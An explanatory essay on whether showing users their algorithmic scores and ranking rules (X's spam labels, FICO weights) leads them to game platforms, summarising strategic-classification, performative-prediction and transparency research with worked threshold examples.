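# Showing users their algorithmic scores, and whether it leads them to game the platform

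## What platforms show users, and what counts as gaming

Online platforms use statistical models to score posts, accounts and workers. The scores determine who sees a post, which accounts the platform recommends and, on some services, who gets work and how much it pays. Platforms long kept nearly all information about their scoring private, but some now show people parts of it, such as a label on a post, a list of the factors that count, or even the ranking system's code. People can use this information to do better work, but they can also use it to manipulate their scores, which is the reason platforms usually give for withholding it.

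X labels some posts as spam. In Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026), a web developer published X's report on their account, which covered 383 posts from July 2026. Two of the posts had a spam label, and X was not recommending them to people who did not follow the account, but the report did not identify them. Since 30 October 2026, X has listed the individual posts if fewer than 5% of an account's posts have the label, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

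The cook might write a better post by cutting the row of hashtags, saying what is in the dish and answering people who ask about it, which would benefit X. The cook might instead keep the same content but disguise it, respelling words a spam filter could catch and moving the shop link into a reply, which would harm X. The cook might also decide that X is not worth the trouble and post elsewhere. If the label was a mistake, X would then lose an honest contributor.

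### Scores, labels and thresholds

A ranking system of this kind starts from predictions. As X (2026) describes its "For You" feed, a model takes a viewer's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that this viewer will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying and following the author are among them, and so are muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, a number X has set for that action, and adds up the results:

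score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The system then lowers scores for authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones.

For example, with invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report, a post with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10. If the author adds "Agree or disagree?" at the end and the chance of a reply rises to 3%, the score triples to 0.30, although the question adds no information. Content written to solicit replies, shares or clicks for their effect on ranking is usually called engagement bait.

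A post on X has a separate score for each person who might see it, because the probabilities depend on the viewer. This makes it harder to show users a score for their post. Credit scores are simpler in this respect, since a lender looks at one number for each person.

A label comes from a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories such as spam and not spam. The classifier usually produces a number too, the estimated chance that the post is spam, and the platform picks a threshold at which it treats the post differently. If the threshold is 0.80, an edit that lowers a post's score from 0.81 to 0.79 restores its reach, but one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.85 does not. The threshold also determines which mistakes the platform makes. The label in the developer's file was named SPAM_HIGH_RECALL. Recall is the share of real spam that a classifier catches, so the name suggests that X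 set this one to catch as much spam as it could, even if that meant flagging some honest posts.

Labels can override scores. After X sorts the feed, a final filter removes any post it treats as spam, however well the post ranked. X's *California Terms of Service Report* lists a wider range of penalties for posts that break X's rules. X may drop the post from search and trends, take it out of the timelines, confine it to the author's profile, or switch off likes and replies.

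### Four things that "showing the score" can mean

The simplest way to show users their scores is score disclosure, in which the platform tells people the score or label that they or their posts received. The cook learns that X classified the recipe as probable spam, but not whether the link, the hashtags or the pattern of posting caused it. This is still useful because, as Leerssen points out in *An end to shadow banning?*, people can see when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, but a shadow ban is by definition a penalty they cannot detect. X says its label reports serve a similar purpose, letting people find out for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). But a report with no labels does not prove that an account has no penalties. Onyx Digital Intelligence's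 *Demoted, but not labelled* found that, in X's code, some accounts are exempt from a reply-spam label but can still have a reply scored at zero, which a list of labels would not show.

Rule disclosure means telling people which features count and by how much. The best-known case is the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States, whose owner sells consumers reports that explain it. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) lists the weights given in those reports as 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit. Someone who knows these weights can decide what to work on before trying anything.

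Users learn less from a social platform's ranking weights. The weights show which reactions count, but not how the wording of a post affects the reactions it will draw. That relationship is inside the model. X writes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system, and no line in the code rewards short posts or penalizes links. Published weights also go out of date. When Twitter (now X) released its ranking code in 2023, readers could see that negative feedback had a high weight, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change such weights often, and the file had already changed once. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language, which is a milder requirement than publishing the weights.

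Nearly every platform also displays outcome counts (views, likes and followers), and users have to work backwards from these to infer what caused them. Sax and Wang describe Tinder users who come to believe, from experience, that a pet in the photos helps a profile, and online communities that try to reconstruct the app's ranking from such observations. Some of what they learn this way may be right, but users can't tell from the count alone why views fell in a bad week. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* lists many possible causes, including a broken rule, viewers who have muted or blocked the author, spam detection, an experiment by X and a technical fault.

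A platform can also explain a particular decision. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform that removes, demotes or hides a post to tell the author which of these it did. According to Logora's *Statement of reasons*, the platform must also name the law or the clause in its terms that it relied on, give the facts, say whether automation was involved and explain how to complain. This gives authors enough information to dispute the decision, but usually much less than they would need to predict the next one. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so spammers may get no explanation.

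Users learn more from the four kinds of information together than from any one alone. FICO's paid report includes a simulator with 24 scenarios, which shows borrowers how, for example, a new mortgage would probably change their score. The simulator combines a rule with the borrower's score, which removes most of the guesswork. The cook, who sees only one label and a view count, has to experiment by publishing one post at a time.

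### What six social platforms show

In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 "transparency cues" from the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They define a cue as a part of the interface that openly refers to a decision about ranking, advertising or governance (moderation and similar interventions) and offers a reason, a way to find out more, or something the user can do. A like count alone would not qualify. They took screenshots of each cue, recorded the steps needed to reach it, and coded where it appeared, what information it held and what a user could do in response. Merging duplicates left 74 distinct types.

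A cue counted as traceable if it led to a history, log or public repository where someone could check the claim, and as contestable if it offered an explicit way to report or appeal.

| Cues that are | Ranking and recommendation (114 cues) | Advertising (67 cues) | Governance (29 cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at the point of decision | 10 (9%) | 24 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Traceable | 8 (7%) | 17 (25%) | 4 (14%) |
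| Contestable | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (31%) |

Guo and Wei conclude that ranking cues are less often traceable or contestable than advertising and governance cues. Their counts support this for traceability, but the comparison with governance is weak because only four governance cues were traceable (14%, against 7% of ranking cues). The gap with advertising is more reliable, and they attribute it partly to the public ad libraries that platforms already run. The conclusion is too broad for contestability. Ranking cues offered a way to appeal much less often than governance cues, but none of the 67 advertising cues offered one.

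The cues were also hard to reach. About half were behind a menu or an information panel, typically two steps away. Settings pages took four steps to reach, and policy pages took five. Of all cues, 41% gave some reason for what the user was seeing, but only 13% described how the system worked.

Guo and Wei stress that these are snapshots, because apps differ by region, device and account, and platforms constantly test new versions. They kept a log of ambiguous cases but do not report how often two coders agreed. They did not check whether the explanations were true or what people did after reading them, so the study does not show whether disclosure leads to gaming. It does show that most people get little information about how ranking works. Anyone who wants to work out a ranking rule, for honest purposes or otherwise, needs a record that lets them compare one post with another, and only 8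 of the 114 ranking cues led to one.

### Gaming and improvement

The standard example of gaming comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Children whose parents own many books do better at school on average, so a school could use the number of books at home in a model that selects applicants. Parents who found out could fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads. The number of books is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality the school cares about, and these parents would raise the proxy without changing the quality.

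Gaming means changing what a model measures to look better than one is, without improving the underlying quality. Improvement is a change in behaviour that raises both the score and the quality. A family that buys books to raise a score and leaves them in the attic is gaming, but if the family reads them and the child does better as a result, the same purchase is an improvement. Gaming need not involve lying or breaking a rule, as Hardt and colleagues note in their definition. Sax and Wang define gaming as manipulating a system's inputs to get a better outcome than its design intended. Both definitions cover the books in the attic, but they can differ on a social platform. A feed designed to reward replies will also reward engagement bait, which may therefore count as gaming under the first definition but not the second.

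Sax and Wang, following the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, note that proxies come in layers: the data that goes in, the outcome the model predicts from it, and the real goal that outcome stands in for. A spammer who respells a word makes the prediction wrong, because the classifier labels the spam as an ordinary post. A post that asks "Agree or disagree?" leaves the prediction accurate, since people do reply, but their replies don't mean the post was worth reading. A better classifier would help against the respelling but not against the question.

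Some cases are hard to classify as gaming or improvement. FICO's "amounts owed" category includes the share of available credit that a borrower is using. Someone who owes $2,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using half. If they pay off $1,000, the share falls to a quarter, and they are a safer borrower. If they instead ask the bank to double the limit, the share also falls to a quarter, but they still owe $2,000. This looks like gaming because the debt hasn't changed, but a borrower with $6,000 of unused credit may be less likely to miss a payment in a bad month than one with $2,000, and the bank presumably checked their finances before it agreed. Whether the request counts as improvement depends on whether it lowers the risk of default, which is an empirical question.

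Sax and Wang treat FICO's entire paid service as selling ways to game the score. That seems too broad, because paying bills on time counts most toward the score. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) instead separates improvement from gaming by feature. People who can only improve may change some of the features a model uses, while people who can also game may change any of them. This works well enough for a simulation, but a card holder can change the same feature by either improving or gaming.

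Whether people manipulate their score or really improve depends a good deal on how much effort each takes. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models each person as weighing that effort against the chance that manipulation or improvement will carry them over the threshold. The cook can respell three words in a minute, but learning to write recipes that people want takes longer.

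### Goodhart's law and the platforms' objection

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. For example, the number of books in a home predicted school success among families who had no reason to buy books to influence a model. If a school uses that model to decide admissions, families have such a reason, and the number starts to reflect who wants a place and has space to store books. The pattern the model learned then no longer holds, even though the model is unchanged.

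Platforms conclude from this that disclosing a scoring rule destroys its accuracy. Hardt and colleagues describe nearly the same inference as what Goodhart's law would suggest about any classifier open to public scrutiny, and they note that fear of gaming is a common reason for secrecy, especially in credit scoring. Sax and Wang report that technology companies make the same argument when they resist transparency duties in European law. X acted on this argument even as it published the code behind post visibility in August 2026. It withheld the prompts for the language model that looks for coordinated spam in replies, and explained in a code comment that this was "to reduce gameability", according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*.

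The objection that disclosure leads to gaming is strongest against disclosing rules and weaker against explaining a single past decision. It also depends on four conditions. Users must be able to learn which features to change from what they see. Faking those features must be easier than improving, and enough users must do it to make the score less reliable. Finally, secrecy must prevent users from learning this another way.

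## How people respond to a scoring rule they know

Platforms that refuse to disclose their scoring rules are most afraid of users knowing the rules exactly. This is also the easiest case to analyse, because one can work out what each user would gain from every change they could make. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the rule, mostly starts from this case.

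In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a platform publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features x. A person who sees f can change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximises

benefit of f(x′) − c(x, x′)

People whom the scoring rule f already accepts have no reason to change anything, and neither do people for whom getting accepted would take more effort than it is worth. Everyone else's best response is to change just enough to be accepted.

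The platform wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, judged on their original x. It publishes its rule before users respond, an arrangement economists call a Stackelberg game. For any rule it is considering, the platform can use the formula to predict who would change what and count the mistakes that would remain. It can then publish the rule that leaves the fewest. To do this, it needs a good estimate of how much money or effort changes take.

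### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of posts is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that posts of 60 or more deserve recommendation. The platform sees only a score, which equals quality unless the author inflates it. An author gains 10 units from a recommendation and loses 0.5 for each point added to the score, so an author can add up to 20 points to get a recommendation without a net loss.

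If the platform publishes a threshold of 60, every author between 40 and 60 inflates their score to 60, and the platform wrongly recommends 20% of all authors. If the platform anticipates this and publishes a threshold of 80 instead, authors below 60 don't try to reach it because they would need more than 20 points. Authors between 60 and 80 need 20 points or fewer, so they inflate their scores to 80. The platform then recommends exactly the authors who deserve it, although many of their scores are inflated.

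The rule is public in both cases, so disclosure alone does not explain the errors at 60. They also occur because the platform chose a threshold as if nobody would respond to it.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a correction of this kind works for a broad class of costs. In the simplest case, each state has a price, and moving from one state to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. The best rule is then a threshold on that price, and a platform can find a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. For costs without such a structure, even closely approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable.

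The researchers also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message. Deleting a malware link, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with little gaming and a partly wrong cost function. The spam was real, but the researchers simulated the gaming, so the test does not show that real spammers respond as the formula predicts.

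### Who pays for the higher threshold

The platform's accuracy puts a burden on deserving authors. Those who score between 60 and 80 have to add 10 points on average, at an average cost of 5, to get a recommendation they would get without the extra points if nobody could game. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted the social burden of a classifier. At a threshold of 80 it is 2.5, because half of the deserving authors already score above 80 and bear no cost.

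| Published threshold | Authors wrongly recommended | Deserving authors who have to pay | Social burden (average over all deserving authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | None | 0 |
| 70 | 10% | Those between 60 and 70 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0% | Those between 60 and 80 | 2.50 |

Authors spend the same total amount at all three thresholds, because at each one 20% of them spend an average of 5. Undeserving authors do all of the spending at a threshold of 60, and deserving authors do all of it at 80.

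Milli and colleagues proved that the trade-off holds whenever people need more effort to look more likely to qualify. An institution can improve on the accuracy of the naive threshold (60 in the example) only by increasing the social burden, and the most accurate threshold has the highest burden of any worth considering. They argue that earlier work chose the most accurate threshold because it considered only the institution's interests. The example supports them, since raising the threshold from 60 to 70 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the burden. A platform that gives any weight to its authors' effort should probably set its threshold below 80. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a threshold gradually, because people are unlikely to find their best response at once.

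So far every author has faced the same costs, but in practice some people can game a score more easily than others, for instance because they can afford to buy followers. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied what happens when one published rule applies to two such groups. Suppose that an added point costs 0.5 for half of the authors and 1 for the rest. Low-cost authors can then add up to 20 points and high-cost authors only 10, so a threshold of 80 would classify low-cost authors perfectly, while a threshold of 70 would do so for high-cost authors. At 80, the platform wrongly rejects high-cost authors between 60 and 70. At 70, it wrongly recommends low-cost authors between 50 and 60. At 75, it wrongly rejects high-cost authors between 60 and 65 and wrongly recommends low-cost authors between 55 and 60.

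Hu and colleagues proved that, however the platform weighs the two kinds of mistake, its best single threshold wrongly accepts only people in the group that finds gaming easier and wrongly rejects only people in the group that finds it harder. A separate threshold for each group would avoid these errors, but a platform often cannot tell who belongs to which group, and it may not be allowed to treat the groups differently if they are legally protected.

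Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising the high-cost group leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the example. If high-cost authors are a slight majority, the platform makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 70. Suppose it then pays half of their gaming costs. Everyone can now afford 20 points, so the platform raises the threshold to 80 and makes no mistakes. Low-cost authors between 50 and 60 lose their recommendations, and those between 60 and 80 have to add more points than before. The platform recommends the same high-cost authors as before, but one at 65 now pays 7.50 even with the subsidy, up from 5. The platform gains if it values the added accuracy more than the money it spends.

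If scores treat groups differently, a high threshold would be unfair even when everyone finds it equally hard to raise their score. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The difference in social burden between the two groups therefore grows as a lender raises its threshold, even if each point is equally hard for everyone to gain. Milli and colleagues used real score data but had to assume how hard each point is to gain.

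### When effort can raise quality

The subsidy does so badly partly because it pays for points that add no quality. The models above assume that points gained in response to the rule never add quality. People should be scored on their original features under this assumption, so a student who studies after seeing the grading rule counts as gaming just as much as one who cheats. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage. The evaluator sees only the resulting features and looks for a rule under which the desired activity is the best way to score well.

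Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of studying raises it by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying by only 1.5, so the student studies. If the teacher counts only the test, the student cheats. With these numbers, studying is the best choice as long as neither mark makes up more than two-thirds of the grade.

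Whether any such rule exists depends on how easily the student can replace studying with something else. Matching one hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If studying added only 1 mark to each, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would be enough, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any scheme that rewards higher marks can make the student study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

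For a platform, this means that the choice of features matters more than how sophisticated the formula is. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a site that ranks restaurants by their reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food improves both measures, so a balanced combination of the two gives restaurants more reason to cook well. Publishing balanced weights could then help, because restaurants would learn that improving their food is the most efficient way to rank highly. If the site ranked on reviews alone, publishing the rule would mostly show restaurants the value of buying them.

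Finding the right weights is hard because the evaluator has to know how each activity affects each feature. The people being scored may not know this either. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who do not fully understand the classifier or how the features affect one another. It also replaces the continuous score with a pass mark, so people stop working once they are likely enough to pass.

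Gaming and quality can also increase together. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who compete on a feed that ranks posts by engagement. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much clickbait to use. Clickbait raises engagement with less effort, but it annoys readers, who skip a post if the annoyance outweighs the quality. A creator who wants to use more clickbait therefore has to offer more quality. Immorlica and colleagues proved that, in equilibrium, posts with more clickbait tend to have higher quality, and they found the same correlation in a Twitter dataset.

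When clickbait becomes harder to produce, creators use less of it and need less quality to make up for it, so the average quality of what people read can fall. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a more transparent metric, which would make gaming easier, might therefore raise quality. This only weakly supports disclosure, because "quality" here excludes the annoyance of clickbait, and readers could be worse off with higher-quality posts that contain more of it. The model also assumes that readers can judge a post before they open it, but clickbait works largely because they can't.

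### Steering people from gaming to improvement

If faking a point always takes less effort than earning one, and people can fake as many as they like, anyone who faces a single decision based on a single score will fake. Several recent papers look for ways to avoid this outcome.

A scoring rule can encourage improvement by taking advantage of the limits of gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* models manipulation as easier than improvement but tending to raise a score by less. People just below the threshold can manipulate and probably be accepted, while people further down have a good chance only if they improve. A firm that anticipates manipulation sets a stricter threshold, which leaves more unqualified people too far below it for manipulation to be enough. More of them therefore improve, although the firm's only aim is to avoid accepting unqualified people. A firm that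 equalises acceptance rates between groups without anticipating their responses can instead reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve.

The best threshold also depends on how much of people's effort improves quality. In the worked example, suppose half of every added point is a true gain in quality. An author at 50 can just reach a threshold of 70, and doing so raises their true quality to 60, which is exactly enough to deserve the recommendation. A threshold of 80 would now be needlessly strict. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a single score. When effort can make people more qualified, the most accurate threshold lies between the naive one and the one that fully offsets gaming.

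However, Shrivastava and colleagues make the strong assumption that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same after people respond. This is plausible for coursework or professional training, but under Goodhart's law it fails in cases like the attic full of unread books.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, use repetition instead. People in their model climb a ladder of levels with rising thresholds and rewards. In each period they move up if their score reaches the next threshold, drop back if it falls below their current one, and otherwise stay. A faked point counts once and is gone by the next period, but part of an honest point remains. Honest work therefore saves some effort later, and its true cost is lower than it first appears:

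long-run cost of an honest point = (1 − patience × retention) × immediate cost

Patience is the value people give to next period's rewards relative to this period's, and retention is the share of a skill that lasts until then. If both are 0.8, earning a point honestly effectively takes 36% of the effort it requires up front. If faking a point takes less effort than that, no ladder can induce honest work. If faking takes more, a well-designed ladder may succeed. Huang and colleagues used a computer to search for the best ladder in four cases, taking people's starting points from credit score data.

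| Immediate cost of an honest point | Cost of a faked point | Long-run cost of an honest point | Best ladder found | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 6 levels | Improve |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 levels | Improve |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2 levels | Improve |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 levels | Game, and stall at level 5 |

Faking takes less effort than honest work in every row, so all four would end in gaming if people faced only one decision. The spacing of the levels also matters. Huang and colleagues assume that reaching a higher level itself builds skill, as when a student who did well in one exam gets more of the teacher's attention. If the levels are too close together, people can fake their way up and rely on this effect to build their skill. If a threshold is too high, keeping up the skill takes more effort than the reward is worth, and people fake their way over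 it or give up. The finding that stricter thresholds encourage improvement comes from a model in which manipulation has limited reach, whereas in the ladder model faking is limited only by the effort people can put into it. A platform would need to know which is true of its own features before it raised a threshold to encourage improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* also treats distance as the problem, and develops methods for placing targets where people can reach them by improving.

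Small estimation errors can make the ladders much less effective. In the first case in the table, a platform that overestimates retention by only 10% sets its thresholds too high, so everyone ends up gaming and the design loses 82% of its value. Overestimating people's patience by 10% loses a third of the value. Underestimating either does almost no harm, so Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that people forget faster and care less about the future than estimated.

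The assumption that faked points disappear is also doubtful for social platforms. It fits exams, where cheating on one doesn't help with the next. But bought followers stay on an account until the platform removes them, and books in the attic still count next year. If faked points last as long as those earned honestly, being scored repeatedly gives people no reason to prefer honest work.

### When the platform refits its model

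In all these models the platform works out in advance how people will respond. More commonly, platforms wait until behaviour has changed, refit the model to the new data and deploy it again, and people then respond to the new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this loop. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

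In the worked example, suppose the platform starts with a threshold of 60, learns the true quality of the posts from human reviewers, and then adjusts the threshold in whole points. It finds a cluster of authors with scores of exactly 60, nearly all of them undeserving. A threshold of 61 would have excluded them and lost only the deserving authors between 60 and 61, so the platform publishes 61. Authors between 41 and 61 then raise their scores to 61, the platform moves to 62, and so on. The cluster contains more deserving authors each time. At 70, it consists of authors from 50 to 70, half of whom deserve their recommendation. Raising the threshold further would no longer reduce the errors, so the platform stops there, with 10% of authors wrongly recommended.

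Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule stable because it is the best rule for the data it produces, though not necessarily the best rule overall. A threshold of 80 would make no errors once authors had responded to it, but it looks worse than 70 in the data collected at 70, because it would exclude many deserving authors who had no reason to raise their scores that high. The platform could discover the advantage of 80 only by predicting how authors would respond or by trying it. Deserving authors are better off if it does neither, because their burden at 70 is a quarter of their burden at 80. Milli and colleagues make a similar argument for preferring equilibria of this kind.

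Some loops never settle. In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, each prediction defeats itself. A traffic forecast would behave this way if predicting a jam kept every driver at home and predicting a clear road brought them all out. Each refit would reverse the previous one. They proved that refitting does settle, on a single stable model, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity, measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's loss (its penalty for errors) curves upward around its best setting, and β measures how quickly the slope of that loss can change as the model or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. If the ratio is 1 or more, the process may never converge.

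The proof also requires the loss to be smooth and strictly bowl-shaped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee fails if any of the conditions does. It adds that in practice one stops refitting when the updates become small. The loop can still settle without the guarantee, as it does in the threshold example, which violates the conditions because a tiny change in the threshold can change the outcome for a cluster of authors.

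When the conditions hold, low sensitivity also keeps the stable model close to the best one. Sensitivity depends largely on how easily people can change their features. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, halving the penalty for changing features doubles how far applicants shift theirs in response to the same model. Easier gaming therefore makes refitting less reliable and each version of the model less accurate.

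The theorem also assumes that people respond to a given model the same way each time it is used. Users who exchange tips get better at gaming over time, so a platform that went back to last year's rule would probably face different behaviour. The platform might have to keep refitting even if each response was small.

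## Whether hiding the rule prevents gaming

Most of the models above assume that people know how a platform scores them. Most platforms keep this secret, on the theory that users can't game a rule they don't know. Secrecy works if those users behave as though there were no rule, but not if they guess the rule and act on their guess.

### The price of transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, express what a designer loses by publishing a rule as a ratio:

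price of transparency = designer's error with a published rule / designer's error with a hidden rule

In their model, a designer sorts people into a fixed number of groups and gives everyone in a group the same estimate of quality. The error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Each person wants an estimate that differs from the truth by some personal bias, and distorts their report to get it:

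report = quality + α × bias

The designer knows how biases vary across the population but not any one person's bias, so can only partly correct for them. Suppose biases have twice the variance of quality and are unrelated to it. People then add half of their bias to the report (α = 0.5), and even the best correction leaves a third of the variance in quality unexplained. The price of transparency is about 1.6 with two groups and 3.5 with four. It rises because finer groups would greatly reduce the error if reports were honest, but help much less when reports are distorted.

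These figures depend on Akyol and colleagues' assumption that hiding the rule is equivalent to honest reporting. The ratio's denominator is therefore the error with no distortion. A designer can never do better with distorted reports than with honest ones, so the ratio cannot fall below 1, and in their model publishing the rule can never produce a lower error than hiding it. One of their own examples casts doubt on the assumption. A professor who wants a student to get an interview may exaggerate the student's ability in a recommendation letter, even without knowing how the hiring committee reads letters.

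### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, drop the assumption of honest reporting. Users in their model see other people's features and outcomes, infer a rule from them, and respond to the rule they have inferred. The firm uses the same classifier whether or not it publishes it, and has designed it to withstand gaming by people who know it. The price of opacity is the difference in error:

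price of opacity = error when users respond to their guess − error when users respond to the actual rule

In the earlier threshold example, authors can add up to 20 points to their scores, and a published threshold of 80 leads to no errors. Suppose the platform keeps the threshold at 80 but hides it, and authors believe it is 70. Authors between 50 and 70 raise their scores to 70, which is too low. Authors between 70 and 80 think they already qualify and do nothing. The platform therefore rejects every deserving author between 60 and 80, and its error rises from 0 to 20% of all authors.

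A better guess might not help. If authors believed that the threshold was 79, they would misjudge only the 1% of scores between 79 and 80, but the price of opacity would still be 20 percentage points because everyone who inflated their score would stop at 79. Ghalme and colleagues identify this as the main danger of hiding a rule. People who game a score cluster just past where they think the threshold is, so a small mistake about it can change the outcome for many of them.

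| Actual threshold | Threshold authors believe in | Error if published | Error if hidden | Price of opacity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 80 | 79 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 80 | 85 | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 60 | 55 | 20% | 0% | −20 |
| 60 | 65 | 20% | 15% | −5 |

The last two rows show that secrecy can also help. Publishing a threshold of 60 lets in every undeserving author between 40 and 60. If the platform hides the threshold and authors guess too low, the undeserving ones don't raise their scores enough to qualify, while the deserving ones already qualify. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, including one where it stayed negative no matter how many examples users saw.

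Their main theorem gives a condition under which hiding the rule must do harm. It concerns the people whose outcomes would differ depending on whether they responded to the actual rule or to their guess. If these people's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate, the price of opacity is positive. For each of them, hiding the rule either creates a mistake or removes one, and it cannot remove more mistakes than the published rule makes. If the group is more than twice as large as that number of mistakes, the new mistakes must outnumber the ones removed. At a threshold of 80, the group is 20% of authors and the published rule makes no errors, so the condition holds. At 60, the published rule already has a 20% error rate, so the theorem does not apply.

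Ghalme and colleagues also proved that hiding the rule changes everyone in this group from accepted to rejected. For a given rule, secrecy can therefore reduce errors only by rejecting more people, and whether errors fall depends on how many of those people deserved to be accepted.

One study tested the effect of hiding the rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Its classifier used six features, such as available credit and the length of the applicant's credit history, to predict whether Prosper had given the request a good risk grade. The classifier was designed to allow for gaming, and when simulated applicants knew the rule and gamed it, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on unaltered data. When applicants had to learn the rule from a few other people's results, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher. It was still about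 4 points higher when each applicant had 4,096 examples. With that many examples, most applicants changed their features in the right direction, but many stopped just short of approval.

Secrecy did the most damage to people with few useful contacts. Prosper once had a social network, and Ghalme and colleagues assumed that applicants could see the results of people up to two connections away. One applicant would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused too.

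The loan requests were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated, and in the main experiments these applicants trusted their guesses completely. Someone who knew they might be wrong would probably add a safety margin. If authors who believed the threshold was 79 aimed for 81, the platform would wrongly reject only those between 60 and 61, and the price of opacity would fall from 20 percentage points to 1. The comparison also puts secrecy at a disadvantage because the firm hides its rule but sets it as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm that could predict users' guesses could find a nearly optimal rule for them. Even that rule might do worse than a published one. If the platform knew that authors would believe the threshold was 70 whatever it did, its best threshold would wrongly classify 10% of them, because authors from 50 to 70 would all end up with the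 same score.

### Users who know last year's rule

People often know how a platform used to work. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study users who know every earlier rule but not the current one, like students who can look up a university's past cut-off scores. Users arrive one at a time. The decision-maker classifies each user, finds out whether the decision was right, and may then change the rule. Users respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that replaced it, with γ between 0 and 1.

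Shao and colleagues find that hiding each rule, instead of revealing it before users respond, multiplies the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and k in others. Here k is the largest number of different starting profiles that people could alter to look the same.

The first factor comes from delay. If γ is 0.9, a new rule has to be in force for seven rounds before it outweighs a long history of an old one, and if γ is 0.99, it takes 69. During that time, a decision-maker who has found the right rule still makes mistakes because people are responding to the old one. If the platform in the example quietly raised its threshold from 60 to 80, authors who still believed it was 60 would do nothing to reach 80, and the platform would reject every deserving author between 60 and 80 until they learned the new threshold.

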